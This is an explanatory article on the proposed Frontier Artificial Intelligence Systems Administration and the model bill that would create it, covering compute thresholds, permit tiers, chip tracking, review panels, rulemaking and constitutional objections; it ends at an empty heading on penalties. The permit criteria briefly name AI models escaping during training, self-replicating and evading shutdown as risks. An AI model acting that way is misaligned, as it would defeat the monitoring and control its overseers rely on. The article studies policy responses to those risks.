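# The proposed Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration

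## The model bill and the agency it would create

The Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration (FAISA) is a proposed US federal agency that would license the most advanced AI systems, track the chips used to train them, and hold emergency powers to stop dangerous work. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, proposed it in the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA). The RAAIA is a model bill, a complete draft law that an outside group writes for legislators to adopt or adapt.

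A model bill has no legal standing until a member of Congress introduces it, and there is no sign that any member introduced RAAIA. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), the web page that carried the bill, offers the text to congressional offices to use in part or in whole, and names no sponsor. Some web pages misreport the bill's status. *The Dawn of Regulation*, for instance, describes RAAIA as a Senate proposal led by Martin Heinrich, Todd Young and Gary Peters, which makes an advocacy group's initial proposal look like a measure with bipartisan backing. CAIP's announcement mentions none of the three.

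This account of the bill's provisions is based on the section-by-section reading in *RTFB* (2024), which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published shortly after CAIP announced the bill. Mowshowitz is broadly sympathetic to the bill's aims but often criticizes its details.

### Frontier AI, FLOP and model weights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems currently available, which can write software, discuss chemistry and plan a task, unlike a program that only reads X-rays. In *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), the Washington technology think tank ITIF gives the usual definition, highly capable models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety." This definition includes both capability and danger, and a legislator who wants to regulate such models has to find a measurable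 proxy for both.

The usual stand-in for danger is the amount of arithmetic used in training. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training a language model takes roughly six FLOP per weight for each word fragment in its training text. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, had 70 billion weights and was trained on about 2 trillion fragments, so its training took roughly 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. RAAIA's lowest threshold, 10^24, is just above that. The measure appeals to regulators because developers can calculate it before training begins, whereas nobody can measure danger in advance. However, better methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, so the systems that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year.

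Model weights are the numbers that training produces, stored as a very large computer file. Anyone who has a copy can run the system without repeating the training. They can also train it further, which may remove the developer's safeguards. A thief who copies the weights gets what the developer spent years and a great deal of money to make, and a developer who publishes them cannot take them back. RAAIA would therefore license the possession of weights separately from training.

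### CAIP and its case for an agency

CAIP introduced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2023 as an organisation that would build a "stop button for AI" inside the US government. It had a team of three and initial funding from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. Thomas Larsen, a former technical AI safety researcher, ran it at first. Jason Green-Lowe, described in CAIP's hiring notice (2023) as a lawyer and policy analyst, was its legislative director and had become executive director by the time the group announced RAAIA. CAIP set itself apart from other AI policy groups by writing legislative text at once, while others were still developing ideas, and by openly telling policymakers that it was motivated by the risk of human extinction.

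The founding post also explains the agency's design. CAIP believed that governments would probably need to prevent unsafe AI development for several years. To do that, a government must know where the computing power is, understand what developers are doing with it, and be ready to shut a project down. Chip monitoring, licensing and emergency powers follow fairly directly from these needs.

In the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), dated 9 April, Green-Lowe argued that "private AI companies lack the right incentives to address this risk fully", and added that leading developers had acknowledged this. The reasoning is the economic argument about external costs. The first company to release a powerful model collects the revenue, but if the model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the losses fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Those losses may far exceed anything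 the company could pay in damages. Competition worsens the problem because a firm that pauses to test loses ground to one that does not.

This is a good argument that companies will spend too little on safety, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe near zero can accept every step and still see no need for a new agency, and much of the dispute over RAAIA stems from disagreement about the size of the risk. The argument also doesn't show that a government body would judge the risks better than the companies do. That depends on whom the agency can hire and who controls it.

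### Where the agency came from

The idea of a federal licensing body for AI long predates FAISA. In June 2023 the executive director of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. Two months later, CAIP wrote in its founding post that it had already proposed legislation for a federal authority that would monitor hardware, license advanced systems and hold emergency powers to shut down frontier development. The proposal also included strict liability for extreme harms, so a developer would have to pay even if no one could prove carelessness. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then published a framework for AI legislation whose first proposal was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. CAIP welcomed the framework in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, and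 particularly supported licensing general-purpose models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading system.

The agency's name comes from a report written for the State Department. Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that briefed officials on AI safety, began work on it in the autumn of 2022. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* dates the start to October, while GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* says the department commissioned the report in November. The firm consulted more than 200 people in governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and the frontier laboratories. The resulting action plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), is dated 26 February 2024. The government commissioned the report, as headlines said, but a disclaimer on its title page states that the views in it are the authors' and do not reflect those of the State Department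 or the government.

The plan has five "lines of effort". The first is a set of interim safeguards that the executive branch could impose within one to three years, including controls on the supply of advanced chips. The second would prepare the government for AI emergencies, the third would fund safety research and standards, and the fifth would put the safeguards into international law. In the fourth, which is addressed to Congress and covers measures four or more years away, Harris and colleagues recommend a "Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA)", a regulatory agency with rulemaking and licensing powers over AI development and deployment. They also recommend civil and criminal liability and emergency powers.

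Gladstone's report became public on 11 March 2024. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) posted the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) the same day, presenting the bill as corresponding to Gladstone's fourth line of effort. CAIP wrote that it did not necessarily agree with every suggestion in the 284-page report but was "proud to be working alongside Gladstone AI". When CAIP announced the bill to the press on 9 April, it put up a new page that did not mention Gladstone.

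It is unclear whether Gladstone took the name from CAIP or CAIP took it from Gladstone. The earliest dated use is Gladstone's, two weeks before CAIP's bill appeared, and CAIP's posts of 2023 mention only "a federal authority". But a full statute takes time to draft, so CAIP must have been working on RAAIA before Gladstone's report was public, and the shared abbreviation suggests that the two groups had already been in contact. The agency's design is easier to trace. CAIP had publicly proposed an agency with most of FAISA's powers six months before Gladstone finished its report, though Gladstone had by then been at work for most of a year and may well have reached the same design independently.

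### The Administrator and the President

A single Administrator, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would run FAISA. The Administrator would write the rules, appoint the officials who decide on permits, and revise the thresholds that determine which systems need one. Mowshowitz writes that the bill leaves such decisions "with broad discretion to an agency", on the grounds that Congress cannot keep up with the technology.

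Because the Administrator would have so much discretion, it matters who can dismiss them. American lawyers call an agency independent when the President can remove its leaders only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework described its oversight body as independent. Mowshowitz reports no such protection for FAISA's Administrator, and the President can ordinarily dismiss a presidential appointee when the statute doesn't address removal. On this reading, FAISA would be independent only in the sense that it stands outside the existing departments, and it would answer to the White House like any other executive agency.

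A sponsor in Congress could try to protect the Administrator from removal, but courts would probably strike that protection down. In Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give such protection to the sole head of an agency with significant executive power. That ruling applies to FAISA as CAIP designed it, with a single Administrator. Trump v. Slaughter, the later case over the President's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member, concerns commissions with several members and would matter to FAISA if a sponsor replaced the Administrator with a board.

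FAISA would be about as cautious as the sitting President wanted it to be. Under the same statute, an Administrator could approve nearly everything or very little, depending on whether they regarded AI risk as a fantasy or shared CAIP's fears. Jules Robins, who read the bill in response to a public request from Mowshowitz and was delighted with most of it, put first among its failings that it is "heavily reliant on top officials very much embracing the spirit of the assignment." Robins thought this was probably unavoidable.

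### The Deputy Administrator for Public Interest

The bill has one unusual safeguard against a lax Administrator. Robins praised it for giving a second person inside the organisation "legal standing to contest an agency head not being cautious enough". This person appears to be the bill's Deputy Administrator for Public Interest.

A deputy with the right to contest decisions makes sense because lawsuits alone would push the agency only toward approval. A developer who is refused a permit has a definite loss and can sue over it. A citizen who thinks the agency has approved something reckless is in a much weaker position, because federal courts require a concrete injury, and a slightly higher chance of disaster for everyone does not easily meet that requirement.

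The deputy's ability to challenge the Administrator is doubtful. Robins complained that the bill's confidentiality rules could stop the deputy, presumably by keeping the facts of a case from the public. An official who opposes the Administrator in a formal proceeding also needs some assurance of keeping their job, and Mowshowitz mentions none. Courts, too, are wary of lawsuits in which one part of the executive branch sues another.

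### Money, reports and deadlines

Permit applicants would pay fees, with exemptions for research, open-source projects and applications on a simplified fast track, and some support for small businesses. The bill sets no amounts. Mowshowitz says any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous. Fees could hardly support an agency whose main customers would be a handful of laboratories, and federal agencies must pass their receipts to the Treasury unless a statute lets them keep the money. FAISA would then depend on annual funding from Congress, like most of the government, which would give Congress leverage over the agency whatever the bill says about discretion. FAISA would also send Congress an annual report with statistics.

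Mowshowitz records no date by which the agency must open, but the bill does set deadlines for some of its work. FAISA would have to define the "extremely high-concern" systems, the bill's most dangerous class, within twelve months of passage, and settle the requirements for deploying them within thirty. Twelve months is a short time, because the President must nominate an Administrator, the Senate must hold hearings, and the new head must find offices and hire staff before anyone can begin on a technical question that the laboratories had not answered. Gladstone's plan allowed for this by having the executive branch impose interim safeguards first. RAAIA has no such stage, apart from the President's emergency powers.

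### Staffing and conflicts of interest

To recruit quickly, FAISA could bypass some of the ordinary federal hiring process and pay up to 150% of base pay in many posts. A position with a base salary of $140,000 could pay up to $210,000. Mowshowitz considers these powers necessary to staff the agency well, but they are probably not sufficient, since frontier laboratories pay experienced researchers several times that amount.

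The rules on conflicts of interest are in tension with the rules on hiring. Senior officials could not own AI-related stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. After leaving the agency, they could not lobby for three years, and they could accept only "reasonable compensation" from later employers. These rules are meant to stop officials from going easy on an industry that has just employed them or soon will.

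Mowshowitz worries about the revolving door, but also that these rules are "too harsh". The dates support the second worry. Had FAISA opened in April 2024, when CAIP announced the bill, a senior official who had worked at a frontier laboratory would have had to leave it by April 2021, about nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. That official would have missed the whole period in which the systems the agency was to regulate were developed. Few people have recent experience training a frontier model, and nearly all of them work for the companies named in the rule. Academics and former officials could fill some senior posts, but few of them have ever supervised a large training run.

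The restrictions apply only to senior staff, so FAISA could still hire engineers directly from the laboratories to work under them. This would bring in some of the missing knowledge, but the final decisions would rest with the people who understand the technology least, and they would depend on advice from recent industry employees. Preventing that dependence was a large part of the rule's purpose. A shorter exclusion, combined with a ban on handling a former employer's applications, might have provided much the same protection while losing less expertise.

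## Which AI systems and chips need a permit, and who decides

RAAIA sorts AI systems into four concern tiers, and developers need permits only for the upper two. For each of the first three tiers, the bill gives one definition based on the danger a system poses and another based on something an official can measure, which applies until the Administrator revises it. The danger is always a "major security risk", the bill's term for the gravest harms, such as those from bioweapons, cyberattacks or AI agents operating without human control.

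### The four concern tiers

A low-concern system has no capability likely to pose a major security risk. At first this would mean any system whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP, and its developer would have no obligations to the agency. A system at or above 10^24 FLOP is medium-concern because it has a small chance of acquiring a dangerous capability. Before training it, the developer must register a plan that states who is training the system, where and for what purpose, the maximum computing power to be used, and the system's final benchmark scores. Mowshowitz points out that it is strange to ask for final scores before training starts, though CAIP presumably wanted a forecast.

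The developer must then test the system every month. If the system scores 80% on any benchmark listed in the bill, it becomes high-concern, and the developer must stop training and report to the agency. The high-concern tier also includes systems at or very near the frontier, on the grounds that nobody fully understands the threats they pose.

Mowshowitz cites the clause that lists the benchmarks but does not name them. Whatever they are, an 80% limit set in 2024 would have quickly become outdated. GPT-4 had already scored 86% in March 2023 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects whose results developers routinely reported at the time. The leading models of 2026, and many small, cheap ones, exceed 80% on nearly all the general tests in common use when CAIP wrote the bill.

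A small model can fall below the training-compute trigger and still meet the one based on test results. Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion weights and trained on about 10 trillion word fragments, which took roughly 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest Llama 2 model took the same amount but scored 69% on MMLU, while Phi-4 scored 85%, partly because it learned from text that a larger model had written. Because Phi-4 falls under 10^24 FLOP, RAAIA would initially have deemed it low-concern and would not have required its developer to run the tests, which the model would have failed.

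Two later American laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set their thresholds a hundred times higher, at 10^26. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that the computing used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months for a decade. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York's total also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), whereas RAAIA mentions only the "final training run".

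A developer who crosses the 10^24 threshold has to register and run tests, and the benchmark result then decides whether permits are necessary. Because crossing it triggers so little, the threshold is easier to defend against Mowshowitz's objection that it is too low. SB 53 depends much more on its threshold, although it requires less of developers. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls it a "very light-touch approach" built on published safety frameworks and reports. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fall below California's threshold, even though US government testers found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. Under RAAIA, such models would at least have to be tested.

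### The four permits

A high-concern system needs separate permits for the chips, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment. Each permit is narrow, and a substantial change requires a new application.

| Permit | What it covers | What the agency would score |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One specific collection of chips | Checks on customers' identities; cybersecurity; protection against physical theft |
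| Training | One system, with the features its developer declared | Maximum intended capabilities and the case that they are safe; a theory predicting how capabilities will develop; plans to halt if the predictions fail; a computing budget and schedule; protection against the model escaping; plans for informing the government and detecting intruders |
| Model weights | One set of weights | Knowledge of customers' identities; protection against theft; limits on access; the danger of the weights themselves |
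| Deployment | One final version, for one set of users | Evidence of robust alignment; traceability; barriers to use in places without adequate AI safety laws; control over later modifications; monitoring and shutdown; the system's ability to advance AI or to spread by itself; catastrophic uses such as bioweapons |

"Robust alignment" here means that a system reliably does what its developers intend, including in conditions they did not plan for.

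Many industries need a licence to sell a dangerous product, but RAAIA would also require a licence to make one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that licensing deployment alone may be inadequate if a model could cause large-scale harm before its release, for instance if a thief stole the weights or the developer used the model internally.

The permit rules would create a lot of paperwork in the ordinary course of business. A developer who adds a feature that the original training permit did not mention would need a new permit, and Mowshowitz could not work out what counts as a feature. Mowshowitz asked Google's chatbot Gemini, and its output suggested that a new button to clear the chat history might count, while a gain in the model's efficiency would not. If that is right, the rule would require new permits for the wrong changes.

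The agency could also attach precautions to a permit, including outside audits, attempts to break into the developer's systems, limits on computing and watermarks on the output. It would have to explain why it left out any listed precaution. It could require insurance too, which Mowshowitz welcomed. An insurer with its own money at stake has a reason to examine the developer's plans, though no insurer could cover the largest losses CAIP had in mind.

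### Scores and favouritism

The bill lists factors for the agency to consider but leaves the threshold for approval to later rules. Mowshowitz liked most of the factors but not the idea of adding them up. A developer could spend heavily on a project, collect as many points as possible, and still not know what would decide the outcome. Mowshowitz would have preferred to make more of the factors fixed requirements.

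The most contentious items concern the applicant. The agency would score a company's "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities" and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. Mowshowitz took this to mean that a company could follow the rules and still be denied a permit, and that an administration could use the clause to refuse Elon Musk or shut out newcomers.

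It is reasonable to consider the applicant as well as the written plan, because the plan depends on the people who carry it out, and a company that has broken its permit conditions before deserves less trust. Mowshowitz accepts this, and adds that rules strict enough to be safe with a reckless developer would have to be much harsher on everyone. But a record of past violations would supply most of that information, and an official can document it, whereas "reputation" also covers what people in Washington happen to think of a company.

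Later events made the worry more concrete. In 2026 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, described the Trump administration's use of export controls against Anthropic as an implicit threat to future frontier models, and warned of executive overreach in what it called a new licensing system. The administration acted without a statute like RAAIA, which might have constrained it by requiring written criteria and allowing appeals. But a reputation score would have given it a lawful reason to do much the same thing.

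### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. By Mowshowitz's count, such a model would fail five of the eight considerations for deployment. The developer cannot trace the users, keep the model out of particular countries, control later modifications or shut the model down, and evidence of alignment means little because users can train the alignment away.

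CAIP tried to soften this result. The bill forbids "automatic determinations" against open models and directs the agency to weigh fairly both their risks and the benefits of collaborative development. Mowshowitz found this incoherent because if a system is dangerous enough to be high-concern, no sensible criteria would let its developer publish the weights. That seems right if the agency scores each consideration honestly. However, the bill doesn't fix how much each consideration counts, so an Administrator who prized openness could count the benefits heavily enough to approve a model anyway. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, was more tentative in its report on open-weight models, recommending that the government first gather evidence for judging policies.

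Neil Chilson criticized the same provisions from the other side. Reason's *Neil Chilson* identifies him as head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, he wrote that open-source projects would have to track the identities of all their users and ensure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". CAIP's director, Green-Lowe, replied in July 2024 in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*. He denied that the bill would force all open-source projects to track users, and pointed to their exemption from fees and the duty of fair treatment.

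Green-Lowe is right about the word "all", because the identity checks are part of the permits and a project below the high-concern tier doesn't need a permit. But Chilson's description closely fits the scoring list for high-concern models, since the agency would score both knowledge of customers' identities and limits on access. A fee exemption would not change that. Mowshowitz read the open-source section similarly, taking it to be about whether a system might pass if it were not really open.

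### The fast track and narrow systems

Developers of specialised tools could use a form of less than two pages. The bill's examples are self-driving cars, navigation, recommendation engines, fraud detection, weather forecasting, the search for mineral deposits, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators. Another clause would exempt existing systems, though presumably only until their developers changed them substantially.

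Chilson charged that the agency would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons", and Green-Lowe answered that the bill "explicitly exempts" weather models. Mowshowitz reads the bill as putting weather forecasting on a fast track, which still requires a short application, so Green-Lowe's answer was somewhat too strong. But Chilson's example is a poor one, because few weather models would be large enough to need even that application. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a leading weather model when CAIP wrote the bill, trained for about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips. That is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP even at the chips' full rated speed, a fiftieth of the bill's lowest threshold.

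Robins had nearly the opposite complaint, that the treatment of narrow systems leaves "a potentially huge hole". A developer might train a powerful model for one task and get broad abilities as a by-product. Robins's example was a model that predicts supply and demand. Such a model would do best if it could forecast the state of the whole world, yet economic forecasting is on the fast-track list. Mowshowitz doubted that a narrow purpose would gain a developer much leniency, but agreed that the list relies too heavily on what a system is for, and singled out image generators as capable of alarming things. Testing every fast-track applicant above 10^24 FLOP for general abilities would close most of this gap and add little work for applicants such as weather offices.

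### Extremely high-concern systems

The bill leaves the agency to define the top tier but lists what the rules should consider. The agency would ask whether the architecture is fundamentally safe and whether mathematical proofs show that the system is robustly aligned. It would also ask whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, replicate itself, or speed up science and engineering enough to threaten national security.

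Mowshowitz answered no to every question, with a small reservation for future methods of proof. A system that could satisfy the last three would hardly belong in the tier, and developers sell their best models largely on their usefulness in science and engineering. The tier therefore works as a ban until someone invents much better safety methods. CAIP may have intended this, but the bill leaves open where the ban begins, which matters more to a developer than almost anything else in it. The deadlines also leave eighteen months between the definition of the tier and the rules for deploying systems in it, when the agency would presumably have to judge those systems under the ordinary high-concern rules.

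### Tracking the chips

FAISA would track "high performance" AI hardware separately from the permits. Chilson describes a registry in which anyone who would "buy, sell, gift, receive, trade, or transport" even one covered chip must file a form. CAIP's reply did not dispute this description.

The case for monitoring chips is that, as the United Nations brief argues, frontier training requires huge computing resources and large-scale development is detectable. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) lists the power to track and license hardware first in its definition of a comprehensive oversight regime. A registry would let officials compare the locations of chips with the training runs that developers have registered, and look into any large cluster without a registered plan.

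Robins objected that a developer might soon train a frontier model without gathering many specialised chips in one place, citing a recent Google paper. Robins compared the method to SETI, the search for extraterrestrial life, which used volunteers' home computers when they were idle. Mowshowitz expected such training to be very inefficient for some time and hard to scale up to dangerous models, but conceded that every option gets worse if it works. Developers who spread their chips across many places would still have to register a run or get a training permit, but cheating would be harder to notice.

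What a chip registry would cover depends on which chips count as high performance, and Mowshowitz complained that the bill does not make this clear. A registry of data-centre chips would still track them if a developer spread them over twenty sites, but it would miss a network of gaming computers. Covering those too would require a form from anyone who sells a used graphics card. The later Chip Security Act avoids this by excluding consumer hardware, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains, but that leaves networks of gaming computers untracked.

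Chilson writes that the Administrator could subpoena witnesses, compel testimony, demand evidence and conduct raids, even in "proactive" investigations that don't target a particular violation. Mowshowitz skipped the remaining enforcement rules because they seemed standard. Federal regulators routinely issue subpoenas and demand records, but raids are less common, and the Fourth Amendment would normally require a warrant for them.

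### Panels, appeals and courts

Human officials called AI Judges would decide on applications. A randomly chosen panel of three would review each one with help from private technical evaluators, and could approve it, refuse it, set conditions or ask for revisions. The target is 60 days, though the bill allows for the agency not having enough staff to meet it. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) later praised a more lenient arrangement, with "a presumption of approval and a 90-day review deadline", in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*.

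Random selection makes it hard for a company to cultivate the officials who will hear its case. It also means that the outcome of a close case can depend on which judges are drawn. Suppose the agency has twelve judges, seven of whom would approve a given application. Of the 220 possible three-judge panels, 140 would approve it by majority vote, so the applicant has a 64% chance. If the company could resubmit the same application to a fresh panel after a refusal, its overall chance of approval would rise to about 87%. Mowshowitz saw no easy way to handle resubmissions.

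A refused applicant could appeal to a board with fixed members, which may consider the matter afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz called this backwards because it gives companies extra chances at approval when the worse error is to approve a dangerous system. Criminal law gives defendants several chances because the worse error there is to convict an innocent person. Robins, however, praised a structure in which "contention" favours refusal. Both can be right if the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest can challenge approvals as readily as companies can challenge refusals, so that official's doubtful powers are more important than they first appear.

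Some readers questioned using judges at all. One commenter under *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a forum copy of Mowshowitz's post, preferred a mostly technical committee with a non-voting legal expert. Such a committee would be better suited to questions like whether a model can escape during training than to questions about a company's reputation.

### An invented application

Suppose a startup plans a model with 100 billion weights and 5 trillion word fragments of training text. By the usual formula, training it takes 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP. About 480 of Nvidia's H100 chips could train it in six months, which makes it a serious project but a small one by the standards of leading laboratories. The startup registers its plan as a medium-concern developer and forecasts a final score of 78% on the benchmark it is most worried about.

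The model scores 55% after one month, 70% after two and 82% after three. The startup must now stop training halfway through, after using 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Because the tests are monthly, training may have continued for almost four weeks after the model passed the limit.

The startup now has a high-concern model on unlicensed chips and no permit for the weights. Mowshowitz mentions no grace period, so a sponsor would have to add one. Without it, reporting would mean admitting a violation. The startup applies for hardware, training and weights permits. Its badly wrong forecast counts against it twice, because the agency scores both the theory behind its predictions and its forecasting record. A cautious developer would therefore apply for permits before starting, or forecast a higher score than it expected.

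If the panel takes the full 60 days and the chips rent for $2 an hour each, the idle time costs about $1.4 million. The same delay on a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $288 million, but a laboratory of that size would know in advance that its next model was high-concern and could apply before reserving the chips. Unexpected stops would mostly affect smaller developers, which are also the least able to afford lawyers.

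Suppose the panel approves, on condition that the startup hires an outside auditor and stays within its original computing budget. Three months later, the startup finishes the model and applies for a deployment permit. A new panel reviews this application and may judge the company differently. If it refuses, the startup can appeal, or it can apply again for a smaller set of users, such as a few research hospitals.

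## Rulemaking, emergency powers and penalties

RAAIA would let the Administrator write and rewrite the rules that determine much of the startup's application, including later thresholds and the scoring. Section 6 of the bill governs how those rules are made. Mowshowitz at first skipped the section as boilerplate, but returned to it after Neil Chilson singled it out as an attempt to avoid every check from Congress and the courts.

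### How agencies ordinarily make rules

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency publishes a proposed rule, gives the public several weeks to comment, and answers significant objections when it publishes the final version. Anyone the rule harms can then sue. A court will set the rule aside if the agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it, skipped a required step, or acted arbitrarily, usually by ignoring evidence or failing to explain its choice.

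Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must also send new rules to Congress, which can cancel them by joint resolution. A major rule, roughly one with an economic effect of $100 million a year or more, ordinarily has to wait 60 days before it takes effect. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, but the President must sign it, or two thirds of each house must override a veto. If a rule is cancelled, the agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same" form unless a new law allows it.

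### What section 6 would change

The Administrator could put a rule into force immediately, without the waiting period in the Congressional Review Act, by finding that the delay would hamper efforts to reduce or contain a major security risk and by notifying Congress. The President can already waive the waiting period by executive order, for national security or an imminent threat to health or safety, but the bill would newly give that power to the head of an agency. Congress could still cancel the rule afterwards, so Chilson was wrong to write that the bill would exempt the Administrator from the Act. Mowshowitz thought the waiver reasonable, partly on the understanding that courts could review the finding of a major security risk. It is doubtful that they could, because the Act bars judicial review of determinations made under it, and most courts have read the bar broadly.

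Under another clause, the Administrator could replace a rule that Congress has cancelled, and the law would not treat the two as substantially the same if the new rule changes "at least one material threshold or material consequence by at least 20%". Suppose FAISA lowers the threshold for medium-concern systems from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, with a $1 million fine for failing to register, and Congress cancels the rule. The Administrator could then issue a rule with a threshold of 6 × 10^23, or a stricter one of 4 × 10^23, because each differs from the cancelled threshold by 20%. The Administrator could also keep the threshold at 5 × 10^23 and raise the fine to $1.2 million. All of these versions would cover a model like the largest Llama 2, at 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and Congress would have to pass a new resolution against each one.

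Mowshowitz, who defends much of section 6, called this clause "clearly shenanigans" and wanted it removed. At first it would matter less than the arithmetic suggests, because a President who signed a resolution against the rule could tell the Administrator not to reissue it, and could dismiss one who did. The clause would help a later President who wanted the rule back but could not get a new law through Congress. It also cites the wrong paragraph of the Congressional Review Act, and a neighbouring clause wrongly places the emergency powers in section 11, which deals with appeals.

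### Rules that tighten more easily than they loosen

Section 6 would also limit judges' power to overturn rules that make a definition or scoring criterion stricter. A judge could weaken or set aside such a rule only with "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would pose no major security risk or that the Administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. That standard falls between the "more likely than not" of ordinary civil suits and the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal trials.

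What the challenger must prove matters more than the standard of proof. Ordinarily a company can defeat a rule by showing that the agency reasoned badly. Under this clause it would have to show that the world would be safe without the rule, which is hard for systems that nobody fully understands. A badly reasoned rule could survive simply because the company could not prove this. Mowshowitz disliked the clause and at first expected a judge to laugh at it, but thought the two exceptions left reasonable room for review.

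A commenter under the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post called the result "a sort of one-way ratchet", because the agency could make permits harder to get almost at will but would need formal findings to make them easier. The commenter also called the shortened notice period "really wild", and counted at least 50 measures in the bill that no earlier federal law had included. The yearly review of the high-concern thresholds also favors stricter rules. Mowshowitz noted that the Administrator must ask each September whether the thresholds are adequate, and proposed also asking whether they are still necessary.

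CAIP's reason for the asymmetry is clear, since a needlessly strict rule wastes money while a lax one might lead to a great many deaths. But some of the bill's initial numbers, such as the 80% benchmark limit, would soon have needed loosening, and the agency would have had to produce findings for each relaxation while its few experts had more urgent work. Chilson objected that the ratchet was undemocratic because it would bind future administrations, and pointed out that agency employees could face prosecution for wilfully refusing to perform their duties under the act. He added that FAISA would be funded by its own fees and fines. If so, Congress would also lose some of the control it has through annual budgets.

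### Major questions and severability

Even a well-reasoned rule can fail if a court doubts that Congress meant to give the agency so much power. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic or political significance. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal under a general provision of the Clean Air Act.

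To address this, RAAIA includes a paragraph, titled after the doctrine, declaring that Congress does intend to delegate this authority, "using any and all of the methods described in this Act". It expressly authorises the agency to make policy judgments about safety measures and calls for courts to interpret the act broadly. This would probably work for the permits, which the bill describes in detail, but less well for a power that the Administrator inferred from the bill's general purpose. Bullock (2026) makes a similar point about a later bill, the draft Great American AI Act, arguing in *Congress Should Do Something* that Congress should write the enforcement powers it wants into the statute because courts have grown so sceptical of broad readings of delegated power.

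The severability clause drew more attention. Most large statutes have one, and it normally keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part. RAAIA's version begins by stating that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. It then keeps the remainder in force unless doing so would be counterproductive for reducing major security risks. If striking a provision would leave the act ineffective, "the Courts should amend that portion of the Act" to reduce those risks as far as the Constitution permits.

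Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, read this as an almost literal claim that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply. The text doesn't support that reading, since it provides for courts finding parts of the act unconstitutional and limits any amendment to what the Constitution allows. Mowshowitz also argued that the exception to severance makes the clause weaker than the usual one, and that it is sensible for Congress to let judges repair a law in line with its purpose. Mowshowitz's example was the 2012 Affordable Care Act case, in which the Supreme Court upheld the requirement to buy health insurance as a tax. If the Court had found that it was not a tax, a clause like RAAIA's would have let the justices turn it into one.

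American courts regard writing new provisions as work for Congress, though they can decline to enforce part of a statute and sometimes choose a strained reading to save it. Mowshowitz allowed for this with the words "if legal". A court would probably apply the rest of the clause and ignore the invitation to amend, leaving FAISA with roughly the protection of an ordinary clause.

### Prior restraint

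Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the whole permit system an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume such orders are invalid. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that national security was at stake.

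Mowshowitz replied that Cato's people "cry wolf all the time", which may be fair but does not answer the argument. Whether the argument holds depends on the permit. A licence to run a cluster of chips resembles a licence to run a chemical plant, and few judges would call it a restraint on speech. A permit to publish weights is a harder case. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A court could treat weights differently, because programmers read source code to learn from it and nobody reads billions of weights.

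If the doctrine did apply, RAAIA's procedures would be vulnerable to challenge. The Supreme Court requires a licensing scheme for speech to have definite standards, a prompt decision and quick access to a judge, but FAISA could weigh an applicant's reputation and could miss its 60-day target. The free-speech objection also has support outside libertarian circles. Haug Partners, a law firm, quotes a White House statement that government oversight of all new models "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The White House was defending a 2026 executive order that asks but does not require developers to show the government their models before release.

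### Crimes and punishments

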